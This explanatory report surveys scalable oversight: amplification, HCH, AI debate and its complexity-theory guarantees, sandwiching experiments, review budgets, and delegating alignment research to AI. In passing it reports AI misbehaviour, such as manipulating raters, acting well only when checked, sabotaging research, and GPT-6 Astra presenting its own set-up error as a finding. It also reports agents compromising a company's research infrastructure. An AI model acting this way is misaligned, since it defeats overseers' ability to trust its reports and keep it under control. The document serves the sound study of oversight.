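# Scoping alignment proposals to what humans could do in principle

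## What does it mean to limit oversight to what humans could do in principle?

Developers of AI systems rely heavily on human feedback. People rate what a model produces, and training shifts the model towards the kind of work they rated highly. This only works if people can tell good work from bad. Researchers have proposed ways to keep human judgement useful on work that is too long or too difficult for any one judge, but many of their proposals are meant to work only on tasks that humans could do, or could check, with enough time and help. Which tasks fall within this in-principle limit depends on what "could" means.

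### Where human judgement runs out

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by who or what can score them. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car is driving well. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system, are "beyond human scale" because no single person can do them or take in enough information to judge them. Learning from how a transit system turns out would take about ten years each time. In practice, developers use something easy to measure that usually correlates with what they want. But a model trained hard to maximise user satisfaction, for example, may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

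AI already does work that its human judges cannot follow. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and confirmed the next day that it holds. No human has read it through, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A proof checker can stand in for the human judge in mathematics, but nobody has an equivalent for economic policy.

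The general problem is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the problem of giving a model accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time.

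People may be unable to oversee an AI because they lack skill or time. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that researchers focus too much on skill. In the more typical case, a person would eventually understand any given action of the AI, but it takes too many actions for people to review them all. Actions that people would never understand, however much time they had, are a separate and harder case.

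Bowman and colleagues tested, on a small scale, how well people answer questions when they lack expertise or time. In one test, participants answered exam questions that called for specialist knowledge. In the other, they had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. With help from an unreliable chatbot, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The method requires questions whose answers experts already know, so it can only test tasks that some humans can do.

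The field is still mostly at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a scheme in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that the main techniques might not scale to superhuman systems.

### Amplification, HCH and debate

Amplification builds a stronger question-answerer out of a weaker one. A person receives a question that is too hard, splits it into smaller ones, gives those to copies of a model, and combines the answers. The model is then trained to predict the team's answers. This improves the model, which makes the next team better, and the cycle repeats. At the start, the model answers at random and the person does all the work.

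Christiano and colleagues use the example of comparing two transit designs. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Each of those questions can be split further, down to details like waiting times and maintenance bills. The split can be inefficient, because the model still has something to learn from if ten copies of it working together do even 10% better than one copy alone. But the person must be able to coordinate the copies well enough to get at least some improvement. The 2018 experiments did not test this, because they used five toy problems with a hand-written program in place of the person.

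HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised version of the same process. A person has an hour to answer a question and can put sub-questions to a machine. The machine answers exactly as that person would, given an hour and access to the same machine. Each sub-question therefore in effect goes to another person with an hour, who can also consult others, and so on down a tree. If everyone asks ten sub-questions, the first six levels below the top contain 1,111,110 people. Nobody could build HCH, but researchers can use it to specify precisely what a person would conclude after vastly more thought than any person can manage.

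In debate, two AIs argue and a human decides who won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing a holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first says the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Each AI is rewarded only for winning, and the scheme relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best strategy.

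Debate saves time because the two sides argue about only one point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that submits a large batch of changes to a program. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value. The argument narrows to a single step of that function, then to a library the step depends on, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The human judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

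### How much time is "enough"?

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the clearest statement of the in-principle limit. Its results apply to problems whose solutions people could verify by "extremely extensive human reflection". One acknowledged limitation is that the AIs must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that careful human analysis could have judged correct, though nobody has to carry out that analysis. In the paper's example of an AI that drafts a long legal contract, the human reads a small, fixed number of sentences however long the contract gets, but correctness still depends on what people would have concluded about every passage.

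"Extremely extensive" has a technical meaning here from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is much faster. When n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps per second finishes in a thousandth of a second, while 2ⁿ steps would take it about 40 trillion years.

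P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Whether the two classes are the same has been an open question since 1971. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, notes that most researchers believe they differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of the question's algebraic analogue on 23 November 2026, a result long seen as a warm-up for P versus NP. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report rumors of unpublished breakthroughs, but nobody has published an answer to P versus NP itself.

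Irving and colleagues use these classes as an analogy for human oversight. Tasks that a person can demonstrate are like P, and tasks that a person can only judge are like NP. Debate is supposed to extend oversight to answers whose flaws a person would miss unless another AI pointed them out.

To make the analogy exact, the theory of debate treats human opinion as an oracle, a device that returns in one step the answer a human would give to a small question. A solution is then checkable if the number of such questions grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. That could mean centuries of human work, though still much less than unlimited time.

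### Five readings of "could"

When someone says that humans could handle a task in principle, they may mean any of the following:

- A person with unlimited time could do the task.
- A person could recognise a good answer when shown one.
- A person could judge each step of a long argument for the answer. (Such an argument is *human-checkable*, whatever its length.)
- A person could understand the answer if someone taught them.
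- A large group could do or check the work, although no member could do so alone.

It is easy to slide from one of these to another, but they disagree about quite ordinary cases.

Suppose the task is to find the two primes, each about 300 digits long, whose product is a given 600-digit number. With unlimited time, anyone who can do long division could succeed by trying up to 10³⁰⁰ or so candidates. That sense of "could" is too loose to be useful, because no group of people would be large enough to finish in a realistic amount of time, and no published method lets an ordinary computer do so either. Checking a proposed answer only requires multiplying two 300-digit numbers. By hand, this takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, or roughly three weeks of full-time work at five seconds each. The task is therefore well within human reach only if the standard is recognising the answer rather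 than finding it in a realistic amount of time.

In Go, by contrast, people cannot recognise the right answer. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can judge a move by AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, without being roughly as strong as AlphaZero. But people can have a second copy of the program play the best reply, then have the first copy reply to that, and so on until the game is over and a novice can count the score. Every step is easy to judge, but the full reason the move is good lies in all the games that might have followed, and the judge has seen only one of them. That game is good evidence only if both sides played it well. The judge may also not know why the move was good.

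Suppose a million-line program has one security hole. A competent programmer can understand any line of it, but reading the whole program at 200 lines an hour takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. Fifty programmers could split the reading and finish in 100 hours, but they might still miss the hole if it arises from how one person's section interacts with another's. A reviewer can quickly confirm a claim that there is a hole in a specific place, but checking a claim that there is no hole may require examining the entire program. Similarly, the definition of NP requires a short proof for "yes" answers but not for "no" answers.

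The Riemann proof shows that a proof can be checked without being understood. The computer checks establish that the code proves the theorem, but they do not explain the proof (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The written version runs to about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), which would take more than sixteen years to read at ten pages a day. Mathematicians may well understand the ideas once someone distils them, though Aaronson expects that to take years.

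For work that no single expert can verify from end to end, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) has specialists rule out wrong answers within their own fields. This helps when the difficulty can be divided by field of expertise. It is an open question whether large enough teams can carry out *any* kind of reasoning, and *Towards formalizing universality* treats this question as decisive for both amplification and debate.

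For debate, the most important reading is that a human could judge each step of an argument. This requires that a human-checkable argument exists and that the AIs can find it, but nobody has to understand the whole argument or recognise the answer at a glance.

### What a guarantee covers

In this literature, a guarantee is a statement that honest behaviour wins under stated assumptions. The guarantee in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues has two parts. The first, completeness, means that if the correct answer is "yes", an AI arguing honestly for it will probably convince the judge, whatever its opponent does. The second, soundness, means that if the correct answer is "no", an honest opponent will probably stop the judge from accepting "yes".

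Getting from there to a claim about a real AI system takes further assumptions, and Buhl and colleagues set out several. The AIs must not hold back good strategies during training to avoid having them reinforced. The rules must not let a debater win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Human answers to the small questions must be right often enough. Buhl and colleagues restrict their case to AI research questions that involve no value judgements, in a setting where a few mistakes would do little damage. Even so, they do not think anyone can currently make a strong argument of this kind.

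The effect of a failed assumption depends on which one it is. The 2025 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues needs arguments that still hold when the probabilities of their parts shift slightly. If a true claim has only fragile arguments behind it, the protocol rejects the claim but still protects against false ones. If a task has no human-checkable argument, the theorems don't apply, and an AI might do the task honestly, do it badly, or try to deceive its overseers. Developers can still train an AI to do such tasks, and the unaligned benchmark, the most capable system they could build while ignoring safety, may be good at many of them.

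## Why do researchers accept the limit?

The limit may exclude much of what the unaligned benchmark can do, so researchers need a good reason to accept it. They have given four, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the others. First, most tasks have no better standard than human judgement. Second, researchers can run experiments within the limit and grade the results. Third, much of the practical problem may come from the effort of checking an AI's work, even work that people could understand. Fourth, an AI that stays within the limit might be good enough at alignment research (the study of how to make AI do what people want) to solve whatever problems remain.

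### Human judgement as the standard

To oversee an AI, developers need to define what counts as the right answer. When no program can determine that, as with a city's transit plan, they usually use what well-informed people would conclude after careful thought. If people would not endorse an AI's transit plan however long they reflected, anyone who wants to trust it has to explain what makes it good and how people would find out if it were bad.

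A survey of open problems, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), lists choosing a target as one of the fundamental difficulties for scalable oversight. Another is verifying that a scheme comes close to its target, which is hard because people only need such schemes for work they struggle to judge. The survey also discusses what overseers should do when an AI trained this way appears to misbehave. They may have caught a real failure, or they may have missed something the AI took into account. The in-principle limit at least defines what it means for the AI to be right, which is that the overseers would agree with it after longer reflection.

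However, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, people can evaluate the process that produced a piece of work as well as the work itself. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow its claims, or can look into the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. With an AI, evaluating the process means studying how it behaves on tasks people can mark and using that to predict how it will behave on the rest. If people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, they can train an AI on level 1 and see how it does on level 2. That gives them some evidence about level 3, which they cannot mark. Tools that reveal what a model is trying to do would give stronger evidence.

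This could justify trusting work that nobody can judge directly, so human judgement is not necessarily the only standard. But an AI that knows when people are checking could behave well on levels 1 and 2 and badly on level 3. Replacing the human judge with another AI has a similar problem. According to the survey, current training does not make language models robustly aligned, and a model overseeing another might have hidden biases or be exploited by a more powerful model.

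Human judgement also works much better in some fields than in others. Carlsmith notes that people have a weak record of reaching agreement in philosophy, futurism and some political debates, and that alignment researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. In these fields, people may not reach a single answer even after careful thought, so human judgement could be a poor standard even if it is the best one available.

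### Experiments that specialists can mark

Suppose a group of people with no medical training tries to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. They may question the model however they like, or retrain it, but they may not consult a doctor or a medical textbook. Once they are satisfied, doctors assess the result. Ajeya Cotra proposed such experiments in 2021 and called them "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'.

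The participants have a capable assistant and no straightforward way to tell when it is wrong, as everyone will with a superhuman AI. In the experiment, however, the experts can catch the participants' mistakes before anyone gets hurt. Researchers then change the method and run the experiment again. They hope to find a method that works the first time, without experts, on many different tasks.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could only chat with the model, which had 52 billion parameters, and could not retrain it. An existing answer key took the place of the experts. The specialist exam questions came from a test called MMLU, and the questions about stories from one called QuALITY. The percentages of correct answers were:

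| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, combined vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The combined vote gave more weight to confident participants. For QuALITY, the "experts" are people who had unlimited time to read the story.

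Some of the participants' methods would carry over to harder problems. On QuALITY, one participant found it most reliable to ask the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then look for that quotation in the story. On MMLU, participants asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation in between, which exposed inconsistencies. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on long chains of reasoning.

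The confidence results are less encouraging than the averages. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the combined vote reached the highest confidence the interface allowed, and 19% of those answers were wrong. Participants sometimes believed false claims because the model made them sound plausible. These confident errors matter more for oversight than the average score, because people have to know when they can rely on an answer.

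The experiment was also small, with five participants in each test. The researchers excluded one person from each test who, without help, did far better than the other participants and better than the model. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, so participants could see which of their methods worked, an advantage nobody overseeing a superhuman AI would have.

Sandwiching gives researchers a practical reason to stay within the limit, because they can test there whether a method works. If a method fails to help lay people oversee a model on medical questions, researchers have little reason to trust it with anything harder. Success is harder to interpret, because it isn't direct evidence about tasks that no human can do. Bowman and colleagues call the experts' assessment an upper bound on how well people can supervise the model.

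Researchers can still extrapolate from experiments with lay people. If a method lets lay people supervise a model as well as experts could, it might let experts supervise a model that is better than they are. Carlsmith doubts this extrapolation. A huge team of crowdworkers would probably be unable to evaluate new research in string theory, even if they could divide up the work and listen to AIs debate it. Human string theorists might be just as unable to evaluate superhuman string theory. Researchers will also find these experiments harder to set up as AI improves, because the model has to be worse than the experts.

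### The price of checking

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 amplification paper, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that money and time will usually constrain oversight long before human comprehension does. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million important actions in a year, and an expert would need 20 hours to understand each one. Checking them all would take 20 million hours, or about 10,000 working years, so the company could not do it even though every action is within the limit.

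Shlegeris therefore sets a budget per action. If the company employs 50 full-time reviewers, they have 100,000 hours a year between them, or six minutes per action. They will miss any problem that takes longer than that to find. They could instead give 5,000 actions the full 20 hours, but then 99.5% of actions would go unchecked. Scalable oversight would be useful here if it let people find the same problems faster, even if it never helped them understand anything new.

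AI companies already operate at a similar scale. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic released, describes an analysis of more than a billion decisions by the company's AI agents in August 2026. At one second per decision, a person would need almost 140 working years to look at them all. An automatic system blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system, which reviews completed work, flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them.

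Code review is a good example of the checking Shlegeris has in mind. An AI agent adds a feature to a program, tests it and submits the changes. A reviewer then judges how good the changes are and whether they do any harm, such as opening a security hole. The reviewer can do this without knowing the best way to add the feature. The debate protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023 fits the cost argument well, because the amount the human reads doesn't grow with the length of the task.

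If the problem is cost, developers have options that would not help with actions beyond human understanding. Large models might learn more from each example, so developers could train them on far fewer judgements and spend much more on each. Speed also matters, because an agent that has to wait two days for permission to act is much less useful, even if the review is cheap.

Shlegeris concedes that the argument does not cover arbitrarily subtle actions. Some would cost more to understand than the AI project's entire budget, so it makes no difference whether people "can't afford to" understand them or "never could". He thinks such cases matter less at first, because he expects much of the danger to come from early models that are powerful enough to transform society but not much smarter than people. A company that spent its whole budget investigating one dangerous action by such a model would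 probably see the danger.

The cost argument applies to work that a specialist could follow given enough time, and it becomes less relevant as AI does more work that no specialist could follow. Shlegeris has argued separately that some useful concepts may be beyond human understanding, so he does not think cost is the whole problem.

Even when specialists can follow an AI's work, they may not be able to check it as fast as it is produced. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) suggests that AI companies could face a similar burden if agents start to produce many proposed improvements to AI.

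### Delegating the rest of the problem

The fourth and most ambitious reason comes from Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment. She has pointed out that an aligned AI might not have to compete with unaligned AI at everything. It might be enough for it to be much better than humans at alignment research, because people could then hand the rest of the problem over to it. On this view, developers can give up many superhuman abilities in the first such AI, as long as it can work out how to make its successors safe.

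Carlsmith sets a lower bar. He wants AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product", and argues that it is no harder to build than a safe superintelligence. So if people can build a safe superintelligence themselves, they can also build an alignment MVP first, and it would do the remaining work much faster. If they can't do it unaided, an alignment MVP might still make it possible.

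The in-principle limit looks acceptable because people already judge which research is at the level of the top experts, so they should in principle be able to recognise such research when an AI produces it. But people usually also have good reason to think that their colleagues are trying to do good research. They may not have that reason with an AI, which might have learned to flatter the evaluators' existing opinions or to cheat on the test. An AI with its own goals might sabotage the research or hold back good ideas.

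How well people can evaluate the research depends on what kind it is, and Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. The easiest to evaluate is what he calls "number go up" research, where the evaluator only has to check whether a precise measurement improved, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. Much of the research that makes AI more capable works this way, and so does some alignment research, such as attempts to reduce how often a model cheats on tests.

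In "normal science", evaluators ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what the hypothesis predicts. These questions are less precise, but scientists have a good record of answering them because they can run more experiments and check the mathematics. Carlsmith puts biology, physics and mathematics in this category, along with much alignment research.

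The hardest kind is conceptual research, including some alignment research, where people have no decisive experiment or formal method and mostly have to rely on thinking about the question. Carlsmith's plan is to automate experimental alignment research first and use the results to improve the tools for evaluating conceptual work, including debate and methods for detecting AIs that scheme against their overseers. Companies also have a commercial interest in solving many of the same evaluation problems, since they want AI to do biology and business strategy. But a company can usually try again after a bad idea makes a training run fail, while it may not get another chance if the bad idea is in the argument that a superintelligence is safe.

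A common objection to delegation is that an unaligned AI could be doing capabilities research at the same time. Its job would be easier because it can aim to improve a single number, such as a model's accuracy for a given amount of computing power, and does not have to work out what people value. Kosoy answers that the aligned AI has to come first, by a large enough margin to build defences against unaligned AI. She accepts that the plan fails if alignment takes so much work that even a superhuman researcher cannot finish before someone deploys a more powerful unaligned system. The argument therefore depends on the size of the aligned AI's head start, and an AI that is good enough at alignment research may still not get one.

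### How much AI research AI already does

AI companies have begun to act on the idea of delegation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gave automated alignment research as one reason to build an automated AI researcher, which the company wants to have by March 2028. The company also admitted that it does not know how to get safely from there to AI that improves itself without human help and remains aligned. At the time, its agents did 3.1 working days of activity for every working day by a human researcher. People stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

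Two months later, OpenAI published new figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), this time subtitled "The jagged frontier". Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI points out that researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so some of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate.

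AI agents' success depends heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model). OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement. They said that people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a major model, that they discussed, but that agents had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

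Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous. The estimate covers tasks taken from about 15,000 examples in the company's records. It may be less reliable than it looks because Claude did much of the rating.

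There is also evidence that AI is speeding up capabilities research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) identifies as most informative.

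These figures give some support to the objection about a race. METR measured progress on the kind of task where success means raising a score, where an unaligned capabilities researcher would have the advantage. None of the figures measures how much alignment research has sped up, so they cannot show whether it is keeping up.

Tests of less well-defined work suggest that AI is not yet at the level of Carlsmith's alignment MVP. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch counts that as failure because somebody would still have to find and fix the mistakes. The models did better on clearly defined tasks like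 coding than on tasks that required judgement.

One of those mistakes would be especially worrying in alignment research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A person could see the error by checking the set-up, but might believe the conclusion if they read nothing else.

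Newer models did not change the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by humans. This preference is a problem for Carlsmith's plan, which relies on AI to help people evaluate research.

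Delegation also requires agents that stay under control while they do the research. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the system it used for training. In August it placed further restrictions on Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. A company that holds back its most dangerous model to give alignment research more time may therefore still use most of that computing power to develop other models.

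## What can be proved if humans can judge every step?

The in-principle limit also lets researchers prove things about oversight. Most of the proofs concern debate, in which one AI, the proposer, defends an answer and another, the challenger, disputes it. In these proofs, researchers replace the human judge with a mathematical model and work out which AI wins if both argue as well as possible.

### How a weak judge can settle hard questions

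In 2018 Irving and colleagues proved that debate, with a polynomial-time algorithm as the judge, can settle every problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the algorithm runs. An algorithm can overwrite its memory, so a small memory can support a very long calculation. One hundred bits have 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, and an algorithm could pass through all of them before repeating one. PSPACE includes P and NP, and most researchers believe it is larger than both.

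Debate reaches PSPACE by alternating claims and challenges. For a problem in P, the judge needs no help. For a problem in NP, an AI only has to find some answer x that the judge accepts. If there is also a challenger, x must hold up against every possible objection y. A chess puzzle that asks for mate in two has the same form, since White needs a move that works against every reply. With more rounds, the question becomes whether there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on, that leads the judge to say "yes". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, questions of this form cover all of PSPACE.

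Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20. Suppose the proposer claims there are nine, with five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The challenger disputes the five, because there are only four. The proposer must then split its five, and claims three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and the challenger disputes the two. This continues until the proposer has to defend the claim that a single number, such as 9, is prime, which the judge can check quickly. If a total is wrong and its two halves add up to it, at least one half must be wrong, so the challenger always has something to dispute. If the original total is right, an honest proposer can answer every challenge.

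For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the debate takes about 200 rounds, even though there are more than 10⁶⁰ numbers in the range. The judge only has to do some addition and test one number. But an honest proposer has to know the true count, and the fastest method Irving and colleagues cite for finding it would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take about 40 trillion years at the speed assumed earlier. The theorem does not limit this computation because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

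For this reason, Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They also treat it as an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their one experiment, two AIs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of the image, and the debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

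### Questioning copies of an AI

In the prime-counting debate, the proposer can state each disputed claim exactly, because it is just a number. Many other arguments depend on something too large or complicated to describe fully to the judge, so a dishonest debater can describe it vaguely and later change what the description means.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how this happened in debates between people at OpenAI in 2019. One question was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase. But the water spills over only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases, and it does not. Whichever part of the argument the honest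 debater attacked, the dishonest one could switch to the meaning that made that part true. The switch was difficult to explain within the limit of 250 characters per argument.

Their solution was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has not seen what happened since, so it cannot adapt its answers to the current dispute. In the iceberg debate, the honest side can ask the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air and then attack whichever part of the argument the answer makes false. If several copies give conflicting answers, the honest side can show the contradiction to the judge. This is hard to arrange with people, but developers can do it with an AI by rerunning the model without the later messages.

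Cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Such a proof may be exponentially long, so nobody could write it down or read it. But the challenger can ask copies of the proposer about any single detail of it. The copies either contradict each other or answer as if they had committed to one complete proof, which the challenger can search for an error. This result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that each can predict how the other's copies will answer.

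### Debate with realistic computing power

An AI in training will not learn to be honest if honesty requires 40 trillion years of computation. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed a form of debate in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. They call it *doubly-efficient debate* because it limits the work of both the honest AI and the judge.

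They also modelled human judgement explicitly in the mathematics. A task is a set of instructions, some of which put a yes-or-no question to an oracle that stands in for human judgement. The AIs can consult this oracle as often as they like, which in practice means they predict what a person would answer. Only the judge's questions go to a real person, so only those use human time.

The theory covers two classes of problem. In the simpler class, someone supplies a plan and the AI has to carry it out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher's plan is to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that ran for at least six weeks, and combine their results statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgement. In the other class, the researcher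 supplies only the question, and the AI has to come up with a plan, justify it step by step and carry it out. These two classes are the counterparts of P and NP for tasks that involve human judgement.

The basic protocol has three steps:

1. The proposer writes out everything it did, including its prediction of each human answer.
2. The challenger points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question. If the step is right, the proposer wins. Otherwise the challenger wins.

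If the proposer's record is correct throughout, no challenge can succeed. If its final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest challenger can find it by doing the task itself and comparing the records. When the AI has to devise its own plan, it first writes down the plan and the justification, and the challenger can dispute those too.

Suppose the caffeine review takes a million steps, and a person would need one minute to judge each. Checking them all would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight working years. In the debate, the challenger might object to a single step, where the proposer excluded a study for having no control group. A person reads the relevant passage, sees that the study had a control group, and the proposer loses. That takes one human judgement, and would still take one if the review had a billion steps.

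The AIs' work also remains manageable. If the task takes T steps, an honest debater needs on the order of T × log T steps. For a million-step task, log T (base 2) is about 20, roughly the number of binary digits needed to keep track of a position in the record. The honest debater therefore does about 20 times as much work as the task itself requires, up to a constant factor.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured how much of a debate the judge has to read. They showed that 23 bits are enough for a calculation made up of a million elementary logical operations. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation the challenger disputes and three more to check its two inputs and its output. They also proved that, for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only in proportion to the logarithm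 of the problem's size. The result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

During training, people settle the disputed steps and the AIs learn from winning and losing. Once the AIs are in use, nobody judges the debates, and users accept the proposer's answer unless the challenger objects. The scheme therefore relies on training to produce a challenger that still finds and reports errors without human judges.

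### When people disagree

The basic protocol assumes that each question has one human answer, but in practice three out of four reviewers might say that a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also proved a version in which human answers are partly random, and checked the proof in Lean.

In this version, the proposer predicts the probability that a person would say "yes", for example 75%. The two AIs then generate a random number together, so that neither can control it, and use it to pick an answer with those odds. If the challenger thinks the prediction is wrong, the judge asks many people the question and compares the share who say "yes" with the prediction. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the outcome more reliable.

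The number of human judgements the judge needs depends on how sensitive the task is to small changes in human opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If every human answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result shifts by at most K points. The number of judgements needed grows with K² but not with the length of the task.

However, the number of human judgements can be very large even when it does not grow with the length of the task. With the constants in the paper's protocol, settling one challenge takes about 20 million judgements when K is 1. For the million-step review, having people check every step would take less work. Mathematicians rarely try to make such constants as small as possible, and the version in Lean uses different ones, so a practical protocol might need far fewer judgements. A high K is a more basic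 problem, because in the worst case K grows in proportion to the length of the task, and the protocol then saves no human effort.

### Are two AIs necessary?

Debate needs a second AI because the classic method for checking a single untrusted machine does not work with human judgement. That method, known since the early 1990s, lets the machine convince a weak judge of any fact in PSPACE, but it requires translating the whole calculation into algebra. Nobody can do that with human judgement, because nobody has a precise description of how people reach their opinions. The judge can only treat it as a black box, asking a question and receiving an answer. The classic theorem is false for calculations that include such a black box, but the theorems about debate still hold.

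Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two AIs of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. They consider the assumption of truthfulness especially worrying. They found that whether one AI would be enough depends on how much the result changes when a few of the human answers are wrong.

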